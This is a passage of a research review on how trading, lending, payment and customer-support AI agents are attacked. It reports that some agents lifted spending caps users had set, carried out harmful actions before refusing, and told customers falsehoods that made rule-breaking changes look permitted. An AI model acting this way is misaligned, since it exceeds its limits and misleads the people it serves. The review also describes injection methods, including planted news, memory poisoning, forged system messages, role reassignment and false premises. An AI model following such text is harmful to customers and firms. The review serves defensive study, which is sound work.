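One day can matter this much because each trade affects how much money is available for the next. This dependence also makes the average hard to interpret, because Rizvani and colleagues compared every altered run with the same clean run. If that run was luckier than most, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. Removing a random headline on a random day would show how much of the 3.67 points comes from the attack itself.

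Look-alike letters moved the return up or down by an average of 4.46 points with FinBERT, 2.0 points with GPT-5 and 0.5 points with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which usually recognised the altered names. Without an attack, however, o3 earned 16.8%, 2.4 points less than FinBERT. If these figures held in general, o3 would be the better choice only for an investor who expected such an attack in at least three out of four 14-month periods.

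### Why a profit does not show that the agent was safe

After an average attack, the FinBERT system still earned more than 15%. Rizvani and colleagues point out that its owners would have no reason to suspect anything, because the loss is visible only when compared with a run without the attack, which they never see.

Some attacks raise an agent's return, so profit alone cannot show whether the agent is safe. Liu and colleagues tested a Bitcoin agent that returned 23.50% over 60 days in 2023 without an attack. Their own attack changed the most decisions but lowered the return only to 22.27%. Three other ways of writing misleading news that they tested changed between 9 and 13 of the 60 decisions and raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%.

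The original paper on this experiment reports that 26.67% of daily decisions changed and that 69% of retrieved items were fake. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, instead describes 26.7% as the share of fake items that changed the trade.

Wang and Saxena steadily fed false news to their GPT-4o-mini agent while replaying two months of prices for six stocks. For each stock, the agent traded with $10,000 of the investor's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Good news from several invented sources that agreed with each other pushed the agent to buy, while a false report of a chief executive's arrest pushed it to sell or stay out. The table shows how much the attack raised or lowered the amount the investor had at the end.

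| Stock | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

Each piece of false good news led the agent to put $16,000 to $17,000 of its $20,000 into the stock. Five of the six investors came out ahead, though Micron accounted for most of the average gain. Bad news cost money mainly when it kept the agent out of a rising stock. A single false report had little effect, with average gains of $30 for good news and $125 for bad news.

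False good news also made the accounts riskier. The largest fall from a peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by 16.7 points for Microsoft, where the investor still finished $503 ahead because prices rose. The attacker decided what the investor owned, and the same purchases would have lost money in a falling market.

Someone who knows that an agent is about to buy a stock can buy it first and sell it to the agent at a higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate that an order of this size moves the price enough to cost the agent $5 to $20, and less for shares of the large companies in their test. Taking that money would require capital and fast access to the market, which their attacker doesn't have, so the scheme is hardly worth the effort unless many agents make the same trade.

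### Many agents reading the same post

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Wang and Saxena use this case to argue that AI agents could make such crashes easier to cause. Human traders usually disagree about a story, so a seller can find a buyer. Agents that read the same feeds, run on a few similar models and follow similar instructions may all try to sell at once.

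Experiments support only the first steps of this argument.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A false post changes one agent's trade | Measured in several experiments |
| Different models react to the same post | Measured on four models from three companies, with three stocks |
| Many agents read the post at about the same time | Assumed, since nobody has counted them |
| Their orders move the price | Inferred from the 2013 case and from how markets work |
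| The falling price sets off more selling | Inferred, and models differ in how they react to prices |

The effect on the market depends on how many agents react. If 10,000 agents each traded $16,000, their orders would total $160 million. That could matter a great deal for a small company's stock outside normal trading hours, but much less for Apple's at midday. Wang and Saxena don't estimate how many agents there are, but they say a crash on the scale of 2013 would require the post to reach agents at the same time in a thin market, with no time for people to step in.

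Their own results also give a reason to expect less uniform behaviour. The same false report had different effects on agents that were about to buy, about to hold or already invested, and real investors' accounts would be in a mix of these states at any given time. Models also differ in how they respond to falling prices. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three 2026 models reacted differently when shown only price changes of up to 6% in five minutes, with no headline. A wave of selling set off by a headline might therefore fade once the headline is no longer new.

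The evidence on herding is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents copied others less than human participants did and relied mostly on their own information. But agents that never copy each other can still act together if their information comes from the same false post. In another study that Ren and colleagues cite, models largely repeated whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. None of the reviewed studies measured herding among agents in live trading.

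Differences in how firms build their agents could also weaken a herd. According to Wang and Saxena, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted harmless-looking social media posts in the material one analyst agent read, and found that arranging the agents well and giving the coordinator suitable instructions reduced the effect. But one agent's failure can also make the whole team fail. Ren and colleagues report that when Na and colleagues attacked the risk manager agent, its decision changed on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days when an attack was possible. If many firms used the same design with the same weak role, their teams would be no more diverse than single agents.

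### What brokers offer and what regulators have said

Robinhood's agent trading product, launched in beta, connects a customer's agent to their account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents use tools published by others. Interactive Brokers advertised its product as "controlled by the client". How much control the customer keeps affects the risk. Confirming every order gives a customer the chance to question a sudden $16,000 purchase, which a customer who has delegated trading would discover only afterwards.

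Wang and Saxena report that US lawmakers have begun to press the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's market regulator, on how it will supervise such trading. Rules against market manipulation already cover spreading false news to move a price. Those rules apply to the person who posts the story, who may be anonymous or abroad, and do little for an investor whose agent has already acted on it.

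Rules for the firms that run trading models are less settled. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk. Ren and colleagues note that the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as novel and fast-changing, and does not cover either. European rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before they reach the market and monitor trading as it happens. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds a firm fully responsible even for algorithms it buys from others. This gives firms a clear reason to test their agents against false news, but it does not settle who bears the loss when a private customer connects an outside agent to a broker.

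### Limiting what unconfirmed news can move

A position cap limits how much an agent may trade. If an agent buys $16,000 of stock on a false report and the price falls by 5%, the investor loses $800. If a cap lets the agent spend only $2,000 on unconfirmed news, the loss is $100. The cap works even when the agent treats the report as true, because ordinary software enforces it.

A cap meant to protect against false news has to limit the change in a position, whether the agent is buying or selling. The agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that sold everything after a headline were under a hard limit of 600 shares, which stopped them from buying too much but did not prevent the sale. The cap also has to cover all unconfirmed reports about a stock together, because if each report could move $2,000, an attacker could move $16,000 with eight posts.

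A cap also reduces the profit from true news. Suppose the agent may invest $2,000 at once and the other $14,000 after a second source confirms the report. If the price rises by 1% in the meantime, the delay costs $140 when the report is true. When it is false, the cap saves $700, assuming the same 5% fall as before. In general, the cap pays for itself on average if the share of unconfirmed reports that are false is greater than

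m / (m + l)

where m is the price move missed while waiting for confirmation of a true report, and l is the loss from acting on a false one. The size of the cap drops out, because every dollar held back saves l or costs m.

| Price move missed while waiting | Share of false reports above which the cap pays (l = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 3% | 38% |

An investor may want a cap even lower than these shares to avoid one very large loss. The calculation also assumes that losses follow false reports, but in the backtests they often did not. It fits best when a hoax has moved the price, which then returns to normal.

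How much an agent loses by waiting depends on its purpose. Wang and Saxena argue that the advantage from news disappears within seconds or minutes, so a check that needs several more model calls may outlast it. An agent that trades on breaking news would then be much less useful. For someone saving over years, waiting ten minutes for a second source usually makes little difference, so the case for confirming news before a large trade is strong.

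The second source has to be independent of the first. Reuters was not an independent source when it repeated CNBC's false tariff report in 2025. Market prices are also a poor second source, because they may be reacting to the report being checked. During the 2013 hoax, falling prices seemed to confirm the explosions, although traders were selling because of the false report. A company filing or an exchange notice is harder to fake, but it may arrive hours after true news breaks.

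Wang and Saxena recommend caps and checks across independent feeds, but they tested neither. A summary of past market data gave Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin agent some protection, but it can't replace these measures because recent prices can't show whether police arrested an executive an hour ago.

Selling is the hardest case for a cap. If the arrest is real, an investor with $16,000 in the stock who may sell only $2,000 at first will lose $700 on the rest when the price falls by 5%. A looser limit on sales would reduce that loss, but an agent misled by a false report of an arrest could then sell all the stock at the bottom of a brief panic.

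## Loan approvals, payments and customer risk checks

A trading agent reads news that anyone may have written, while a lending agent mostly reads what the borrower has submitted. The lender can check many of the borrower's claims against records the borrower doesn't control, and usually has more time to do so than a trader would.

### From application to payout

In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) built a small consumer-lending desk. An intake agent reads the application and extracts the applicant's name, account, amount, currency and purpose. An underwriting agent reads these fields and the applicant's original text, then recommends whether to approve the loan. The system then pays out the money and sends a notice.

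Planted text enters at intake and can do different damage at each later step. During extraction, it can make the agent record the wrong amount, so every check that relies on that field uses the wrong figure. During underwriting, it can supply reasons to approve, such as a false claim that a bank employee has already agreed to the loan. At payout, the money goes to the account number the agent copied from the application. Tools that check a finished file against lending policy read the same documents again, including the planted text.

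Some designs give the model much less to read. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a test of whether AI underwriters treat US mortgage applicants fairly, gave the model no letter from the applicant and only eight fields, including income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. This leaves almost no room for instruction injection, but it doesn't stop data injection. An applicant who overstates their income also lowers their reported debt-to-income ratio, and both numbers look normal.

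### A loan limit inside and outside the model

Arslan wrote 50 loan applications for a lender with a limit of €5,000 per loan. Twenty were ordinary, 12 were for more than the limit, 10 contained injected text and 8 were malformed. Both agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

Two versions of the system worked from the same model outputs. The plain version paid whenever the underwriter recommended it. The other version used Janus, which requires recorded evidence before an action takes effect. A separate program compares the extracted amount with the limit. Janus writes each proposal and decision to a signed log before the payment can go ahead. An auditor can later recompute every decision from the log without calling the model.

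| | Limit in the underwriter's prompt | Limit removed | Limit removed, currency unit stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans the model approved, of 20 | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Loans over the limit the model approved | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Loans over the limit paid without Janus | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Loans over the limit paid with Janus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the limit in its prompt, the underwriter refused all 22 applications that asked for too much or contained planted text, so Janus had nothing left to block. The middle column is hard to interpret because the sentence Arslan removed also contained the only indication that amounts were in cents, and the model then misread many ordinary loans.

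Three of the six approvals in the last column involved no planted text. The model approved €7,500 for tuition, €15,000 for solar panels and €5,500 for medical costs as reasonable. The other three applications, for €8,000 to €25,000, contained planted claims that the loan was small, that a branch manager had approved it or that the applicant was an important customer.

Arslan notes that a three-line amount check would have stopped the same six payments without Janus. The experiment therefore supports enforcing the limit outside the model, and Janus adds a record that others can verify. The sample is too small to show how often a model would approve such loans, because six approvals out of 20 loans recorded as over the limit are consistent with a true rate from 12% to 54%.

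### When the extracted amount is wrong

Arslan then replaced the underwriter with a program that approved everything. The amount check blocked all 20 loans recorded as over the limit in one run and all 21 in another. But the system paid some loans whose recorded amount was lower than the application supported, four in the first run and three in the second. Planted text caused two of the errors in the first run. Arslan had labelled these two applications as requests for €40,000 and €60,000, though the second application was ambiguous, and the intake agent recorded €4,000 for each.

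The system paid only €4,000 on each, because the payment used the same wrong figure as the check. The loss could be much larger if the payout step took the amount from another copy of the application.

The real underwriter had refused both loans. It rejected one because of the larger amount in the original text, and the other only because the applicant gave no purpose. The original text helps an underwriter catch extraction errors, but it also exposes the underwriter to planted reasons for approval. A lender can avoid errors in extracting the amount by having applicants type it into a numeric field.

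Janus added a median of 136 to 162 milliseconds to each completed loan, while the model took more than a second. Arslan measured this on one laptop, processing one loan at a time, and excluded the waiting time for the amount check. In these runs, Janus relied on the lending software to obey a refusal.

While designing the experiment, Arslan found a serious flaw in Janus that let a person's approval of a payment of 100 count for a payment of 1,000,000. The system had tied the approval to the attempt rather than the amount, and its own audit accepted the resulting log. Later changes closed five ways around the first fix. European payment rules already require that any change to the amount or payee cancel the authentication.

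### Requests that talk an agent past a check

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested direct requests instead of planted documents. The attacker sends messages to the agent, sometimes posing as a colleague or a regulator. A loan applicant could do this only if the lender let customers talk to an agent that can approve loans or move money. The results are therefore weak evidence about hidden text in a payslip, but they show how well an agent sticks to a check when someone gives it a reason not to.

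FinVault, released in January 2026, simulates 31 financial jobs, including loan approval, insurance claims and cross-border transfers. Each simulation has working tools and a database that the agent can change. An attack succeeds if the agent breaks a defined rule, for example by approving a loan above the limit that a tool returned, or by sending money after a sanctions check found a match. FinVault includes 856 attacks, eight for each of 107 possible violations.

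| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

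The last column is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. If the eight attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5 had been independent, they would have exploited about 42% of the weaknesses. They exploited 26%, so the successes were concentrated on certain rules. A bank could look for those rules and enforce them in software.

On average across the ten models, assigning the agent a new role worked most often (33%), followed by forged system messages (31%). Encoded requests worked least often (21%). Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates partly to its tendency to ask for clarification before acting. They don't report how often each model completed legitimate requests, so their results don't show how much this caution reduces useful work.

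They also report that lending is safer than insurance, with attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeding 41.3% of the time in lending and 65.2% in insurance, and suggest this is because lending has clearer numerical rules. However, their list of scenarios puts insurance claims under lending, and supply-chain credit and online loan collection under insurance. The published lending percentages are consistent with the number of cases in that mixed group, but not with the number in the paper's summary of categories, so the comparison is poor evidence about either business. A single case better supports the explanation about numerical rules. An agent with a clear formula for the maximum loan refused an applicant who wanted 1.5 million yuan on a monthly income of 15,000.

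The researchers tested three guards on the same attacks and on 107 harmless requests.

| Guard | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless requests more often than attacks. If ten requests in a thousand were attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about six of them and flag about 296 harmless ones. Both guards check for broad categories of harmful content, such as crime or privacy violations, and much ordinary banking work touches on these subjects. A guard made for prompt injection might do better.

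### Stored text that redirects a payment

Planted text can also stay in an agent's memory until someone asks for a payment. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source system for agents that handle cryptocurrency. They used a message on the chat service Discord to add false entries to the conversation history that the agents share across users and platforms. When a user later requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network, but a simpler attack that openly requested a transfer in a reply on X moved a tiny amount of real currency.

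Labelling outside text as untrusted stopped the attack that made an open request but not the one that altered the agent's memory, because the agent treated the false entries as a record of its own past. Patlan and colleagues then built a wider benchmark and ran it on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instructions planted in retrieved content almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but altered memory worked in 55.1% of cases on the most advanced model.

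Extra training on such attacks cut their success rate against Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, from 85.1% to 1.7% in one-step tasks. The benchmark inserted the false memories directly, so its rates don't reflect how hard it is to plant them. A lending agent that keeps notes on customers could have the same weakness if a note from one conversation can change the payee in another.

### Attempts and confirmed losses

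In 2026, several security companies found text aimed at agents that can pay, but a planted instruction is not evidence that anyone lost money.

| Case | What the attacker wanted | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two websites, reported in April | A $5,000 PayPal payment on one, a donation on the other | None reported |
| Chatbot wallet, May | Tokens worth about $174,000 | Confirmed by the wallet service |
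| Fake software documentation, July | $3 for a licence key | No payment by an agent shown |
| Fake invoices by email, October | About $88,000 | None reported |

Sewani described the first two sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The fake documentation was part of the campaigns that Mascellino covered in July. Zscaler tested it in a sandbox on 26 models, which had a payment tool and no spending limit. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested, so that money may have come from earlier fraud. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses.

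The October invoices targeted financial controllers. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the invoices combined an ordinary fraud aimed at the human reader with invisible text for any agent that handled the email.

The confirmed loss involved Grok, the chatbot on X, whose account had a wallet through a service called Bankr. An attacker posted an encoded message that led Grok to issue a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that Bankr blamed prompt injection. AMBCrypto reported that the attacker returned an estimated 80% to 88% of the money, though official statements had not fully verified this. The attack used a public message to the agent rather than hidden text on a web page, and Google's web scan would probably have missed it because the archive leaves out most social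 media.

A spending cap reduces such losses only if the agent cannot change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models lifted caps that users had set in a test by Cornell Tech and Yale. It is also unsettled who should pay when an agent sends money to a fraudster, the subject of *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank.

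### What a lender can check

Lenders can confirm some parts of an application without relying on the applicant:

| Field | Independent record | What still rests on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Official identity records | Whether the applicant is acting for someone else |
| Income | Data from the employer, tax office or bank | Cash earnings and future income |
| Existing debts | Credit bureau | Private loans |
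| Sanctions | Official lists | Undisclosed owners or partners |
| Purpose | The seller, for a specific purchase | How the borrower will use unrestricted money |

These records help only if the lender obtains them directly. A payslip the applicant uploads is still the applicant's text, even if it carries an employer's logo. A sanctions list is independent, but the agent searches it for a name taken from the application, so the lender has to confirm the applicant's identity first.

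The agent must also be unable to ignore a check's result. In one FinVault scenario, the transfer tool has a setting that overrides the sanctions check, and the attacker tries to persuade the agent to use it. A bank can remove that setting from the agent's tool and have a person decide unclear matches.

When no record can confirm a claim, the lender can ask for more evidence or refuse the loan. US mortgage lenders already have a standard reason for such refusals, "unverifiable information", which was one of the nine reasons the model could choose in *Hidden in the Reasons*. Refusing more loans for this reason would stop some false claims but also turn away honest people who are paid in cash or have little credit history.

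## Refunds and account changes by support agents

Lenders can take days over an application, but customers expect a support agent to resolve a refund request or a lost password in one conversation. The agent also has to listen to the customer, who stands to gain from its decision.

### From message to tool call

To handle a refund request for a pair of headphones, a support agent might identify the customer, look up the order, read the returns policy, decide whether to approve the refund, and call a function to issue it. Outsiders can supply some of the text the agent reads.

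| Step | What the agent reads | What an outsider may have written |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Login record, name, order number | Anything the customer typed |
| Fetch the order | Date, price, delivery status | Order notes, gift messages |
| Read the policy | The company's rules | Usually nothing, unless someone has planted a false rule |
| Decide | The conversation and earlier tickets | Emails, attachments, old ticket comments |
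| Act | The refund function's reply | The destination of the refund, if the customer chose it |

A customer who argues in the chat is addressing the agent directly, and a guard can't simply block the argument, because customers use the chat to ask for refunds. Attachments, order notes and old tickets are content the agent retrieves, so planting text in them is indirect prompt injection. Someone other than the customer, such as a marketplace seller, may have written that text. It can also go unread until another agent mistakes it for part of the company's own history, much as the cryptocurrency agents trusted false entries in their memory.

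*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks the agent to summarise a ticket's status. In one of the ticket's comments, the customer says that an employee has already promised a discount and a full refund. The comment gives the agent no instructions, so this is data injection. If the agent repeats the claim as fact, the next reader will find it in a summary written by the company's own system.

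Agents differ in whether they resist malicious users or planted text better. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents in 14 simulated fields of work, using models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents built on three of the four frameworks yielded more often to a malicious user than to planted text. Gemini-based agents resisted the user better than the planted text.

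### Ten kinds of support desk

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) is a benchmark of 100 manipulative customer messages for ten kinds of support desk. Zhang sent them to GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the attacks were direct. The agents had no tools or order records, and each gave a single reply.

Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted a 4 or a 5 as a success. A reply earned a 4 if the agent agreed to the request but admitted that it lacked the access to carry it out. The rates therefore measure what the agents promised, including some actions they could not carry out.

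Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline desk and 28% against the hotel desk. The rate was roughly 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics hotline, and 2% to 6% for the housing, health care and second-hand desks. After adjusting for the desk and the judge, Zhang estimated success rates of 26.5% against DeepSeek, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude. GPT-5 was clearly more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o.

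| Technique | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|
| Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts | 26% |
| Adding a trigger or pressure at the end | 19% |
| Claiming authority or giving the agent a new role | 12% |
| Encoding or disguising the request | 12% |
| Telling the agent to forget its rules | 10% |

Zhang doesn't explain why the airline desk was so weak, but the prompts in the paper's appendix suggest possible reasons. The airline agent has instructions to be agreeable and reassuring and to keep goodwill within caps, but they don't state what the caps are. The airline messages in the appendix are requests for a refund and a waived fare difference, which real airline staff sometimes grant. Many of the health care messages are requests for patients' records, which models learn to refuse in almost any setting. The hotel messages include requests for both free upgrades and guests' private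 details, which fits the hotel's place in the ranking.

The bank's results weaken this explanation somewhat. Its agent had equally agreeable instructions and could also waive fees as goodwill, yet attacks there succeeded far less often. With about ten messages per desk, a few easy ones could also move a desk far up the list. The result gives an airline reason to test its own agent, but it is poor evidence that airlines in general have weaker agents than hotels.

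A support agent's promise can cost a company money even if the agent has no power to fulfil it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement fare after travelling. Nobody had manipulated the chatbot into getting the policy wrong. A customer who obtained a promise by deceiving the agent would probably have a much weaker claim.

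### Requests that the policy forbids

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) gave agents working tools and a written policy, and counted what they did. It started from τ-bench, a set of simulated support tasks at an airline and an online shop. τ-bench's original score measures whether an agent completed a task correctly, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that wrongly paid out from one that got confused and did nothing.

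To find the cases that mattered, the researchers ran an agent on the 50 airline tasks with orders to satisfy the customer whatever the policy. They then compared its actions with the correct ones:

ΔA = A_free \ A_gold

Here A_free is the set of actions that the unrestricted agent took, A_gold is the set of correct actions, and ΔA is the set of actions in A_free but not in A_gold. The researchers inspected the actions in ΔA by hand and kept those that broke the policy, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, which gave them 20 airline cases. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action that the customer wanted. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which produced another 30 cases.

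The attacker, CRAFT, is a team of models that reads the company's policy, invents a false premise, chooses which facts to leave out and then talks to the agent for up to 30 turns. The table shows results with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Agent's model | Airline, plain request | Airline, CRAFT | Airline, CRAFT, at least once in four tries | Shop, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% |
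| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3% | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 58.8% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% |

GPT-4o granted forbidden requests in 42.5% of attempts when customers simply asked, without using any strategy. CRAFT raised that rate by 27.5 points but added almost nothing to DeepSeek-V3's rate. Much of what looks like vulnerability to manipulation therefore comes from agents applying their policies badly.

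General-purpose tricks worked little better than a plain request against GPT-4o. Emotional pressure worked in 50% of attempts and ordering the agent to drop its instructions in 47.5%. A well-known jailbreak prompt worked in 35%, less often than the plain request. When the researchers removed the part of CRAFT that invents false premises, its success rate fell from 70% to about 47%. Removing the part that decides what to leave out lowered it by only 2.5 points. CRAFT therefore relied mostly on false claims about things an airline can look up, such as travel insurance or a cancelled flight.

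That may also explain the gap between the airline and the shop. The shop's added rule came with a verification tool, while the airline's rules depended on booking details that the agent could take from the customer instead of the record. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible. CRAFT also had the full policy, as a customer would if the company publishes its rules.

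The researchers tested three changes to the prompt as defences. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer helped little. Repeating the whole policy before every reply helped more, and repeating only the passages relevant to the request helped most. But an agent reminded of the insurance rule still has to find out whether the passenger bought insurance. With four attempts per case, CRAFT succeeded in more than 80% of cases against the best defence, averaged over the five models.

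### Newer models

Crude commands may no longer work on the best models in this setting, though ordinary politeness still does. *Context2Agent Bench* (November 2026) tested airline support agents running on models including Claude Opus 5.5. One ticket about a change fee contained a command to pay out a travel credit. No agent paid it in 144 attempts, though three attempts crashed before the agent could act. Even agents without a rule against such commands refused. Every attempt used the same obvious command, so the result is little evidence of how agents would handle better-hidden ones.

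In another case, a man politely asked for a family exception so he could get a refund on his sister's booking. The agents refunded him in 34 of 36 attempts, so a polite request was usually enough to get a refund on someone else's booking. His message contained nothing for an injection guard to detect, and he may well have been telling the truth.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests support agents against simulated attackers posing as customers. The attackers can't see the shop's policy and change tactics whenever the agent refuses, for example by claiming urgency or an earlier agent's approval. Averaged over six models, these attacks raised the failure rate by 17.5% compared with four earlier methods. When the attacker first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the failure rate rose by a further 17.0%.

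Those failures include cases where the agent resisted the attack but then denied the customer something they were allowed to have, so the total overstates the number of wrongful payouts. The researchers count these cases because an agent that refuses everybody is useless. Two defences reduced failures by only 8.4% and 9.4% on average, and neither consistently improved the balance between stopping attackers and serving honest customers.

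In the DTap tests, Chen and colleagues found that agents built on OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out the harmful action and refused afterwards, probably because they send several tool calls at once. A refusal in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the company kept its money, and anyone who tests a support agent should check the account balance as well as the reply.

Test results also depend on which model plays the attacker. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents that pairs fraudsters with matched honest customers, uses the small model GPT-5.4 Nano as the fraudster. Heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 often refuse the role, and a reluctant attacker would make every bank look secure.

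### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. In the announcement, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026), Meta said the system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes.

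Attackers used the assistant to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password. The stolen accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official.

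The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, presents that number as a minimum. However, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count of 37 Nebraska users as an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords. For the same reason, the total is presumably an upper bound too.

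Meta wrote that attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The hackers who released the video reported the same limit. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote instead that the new email address let attackers complete two-factor authentication. Meta and the hackers' version is more believable because they had little reason to coordinate.

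Experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reported the view that attackers had persuaded the chatbot through prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the chatbot to human support staff, whom fraudsters have long talked into handing over accounts.

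Others saw a missing identity check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. The security company Check Point described it as an authorization problem, because the assistant was part of account recovery without enough independent verification. Meta gave a narrower explanation, blaming a bug in a separate code path that failed to compare the address supplied in the chat with the one on file. It maintained that the assistant "functioned as intended".

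The missing check explains the case better. The attackers hardly had to persuade the assistant, and a comparison with the address on file would have stopped the reset however willing the model was. If Meta had only trained the model to be more suspicious, anyone with a more convincing story could still have used the reset. Still, Meta's wording suits a company selling AI support. Letting an assistant pass a stranger's address to a password reset is a design mistake, even if the bug was elsewhere.

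Meta wrote that it disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the assistant. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reported that more users lost access the day after Meta's spokesperson said the problem was fixed.

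### Safeguards and their cost to honest customers

No experiment compares the main safeguards side by side, so their order here, from most to least effective, is a judgement based on which of the failures above each would have prevented.

A support agent first needs proof of identity from outside the conversation, such as a login, a passkey or a code sent to an address already on file. A name or an order number isn't enough, because a stranger can type those too. A check of this kind would have stopped the Instagram resets and kept the brother from getting a refund on his sister's booking without her consent. The agent must not be able to skip this check, just as it must not be able to skip a bank's sanctions check.

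This most hurts customers who have lost both their phone and their old email account, and account recovery exists largely for them. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security describes waits of weeks to recover a locked Instagram account, the problem Meta's assistant was meant to solve. People who handle bookings for an elderly parent are also hurt, unless the company lets account holders name a helper in advance.

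Ordinary software can then calculate eligibility from the order record. The agent passes on an order number, and a program looks up the purchase date, ticket type and any insurance, then returns the amount due. The agent cannot enter a claim that the customer is insured, so the lies that made CRAFT effective cannot affect the calculation.

This also prevents mistakes the agent makes unprompted. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined 227 rule-breaking changes that four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, made in simulated support work. The agent told the customer something false before 26% of these changes that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agents did not do this before any of 667 permitted changes.

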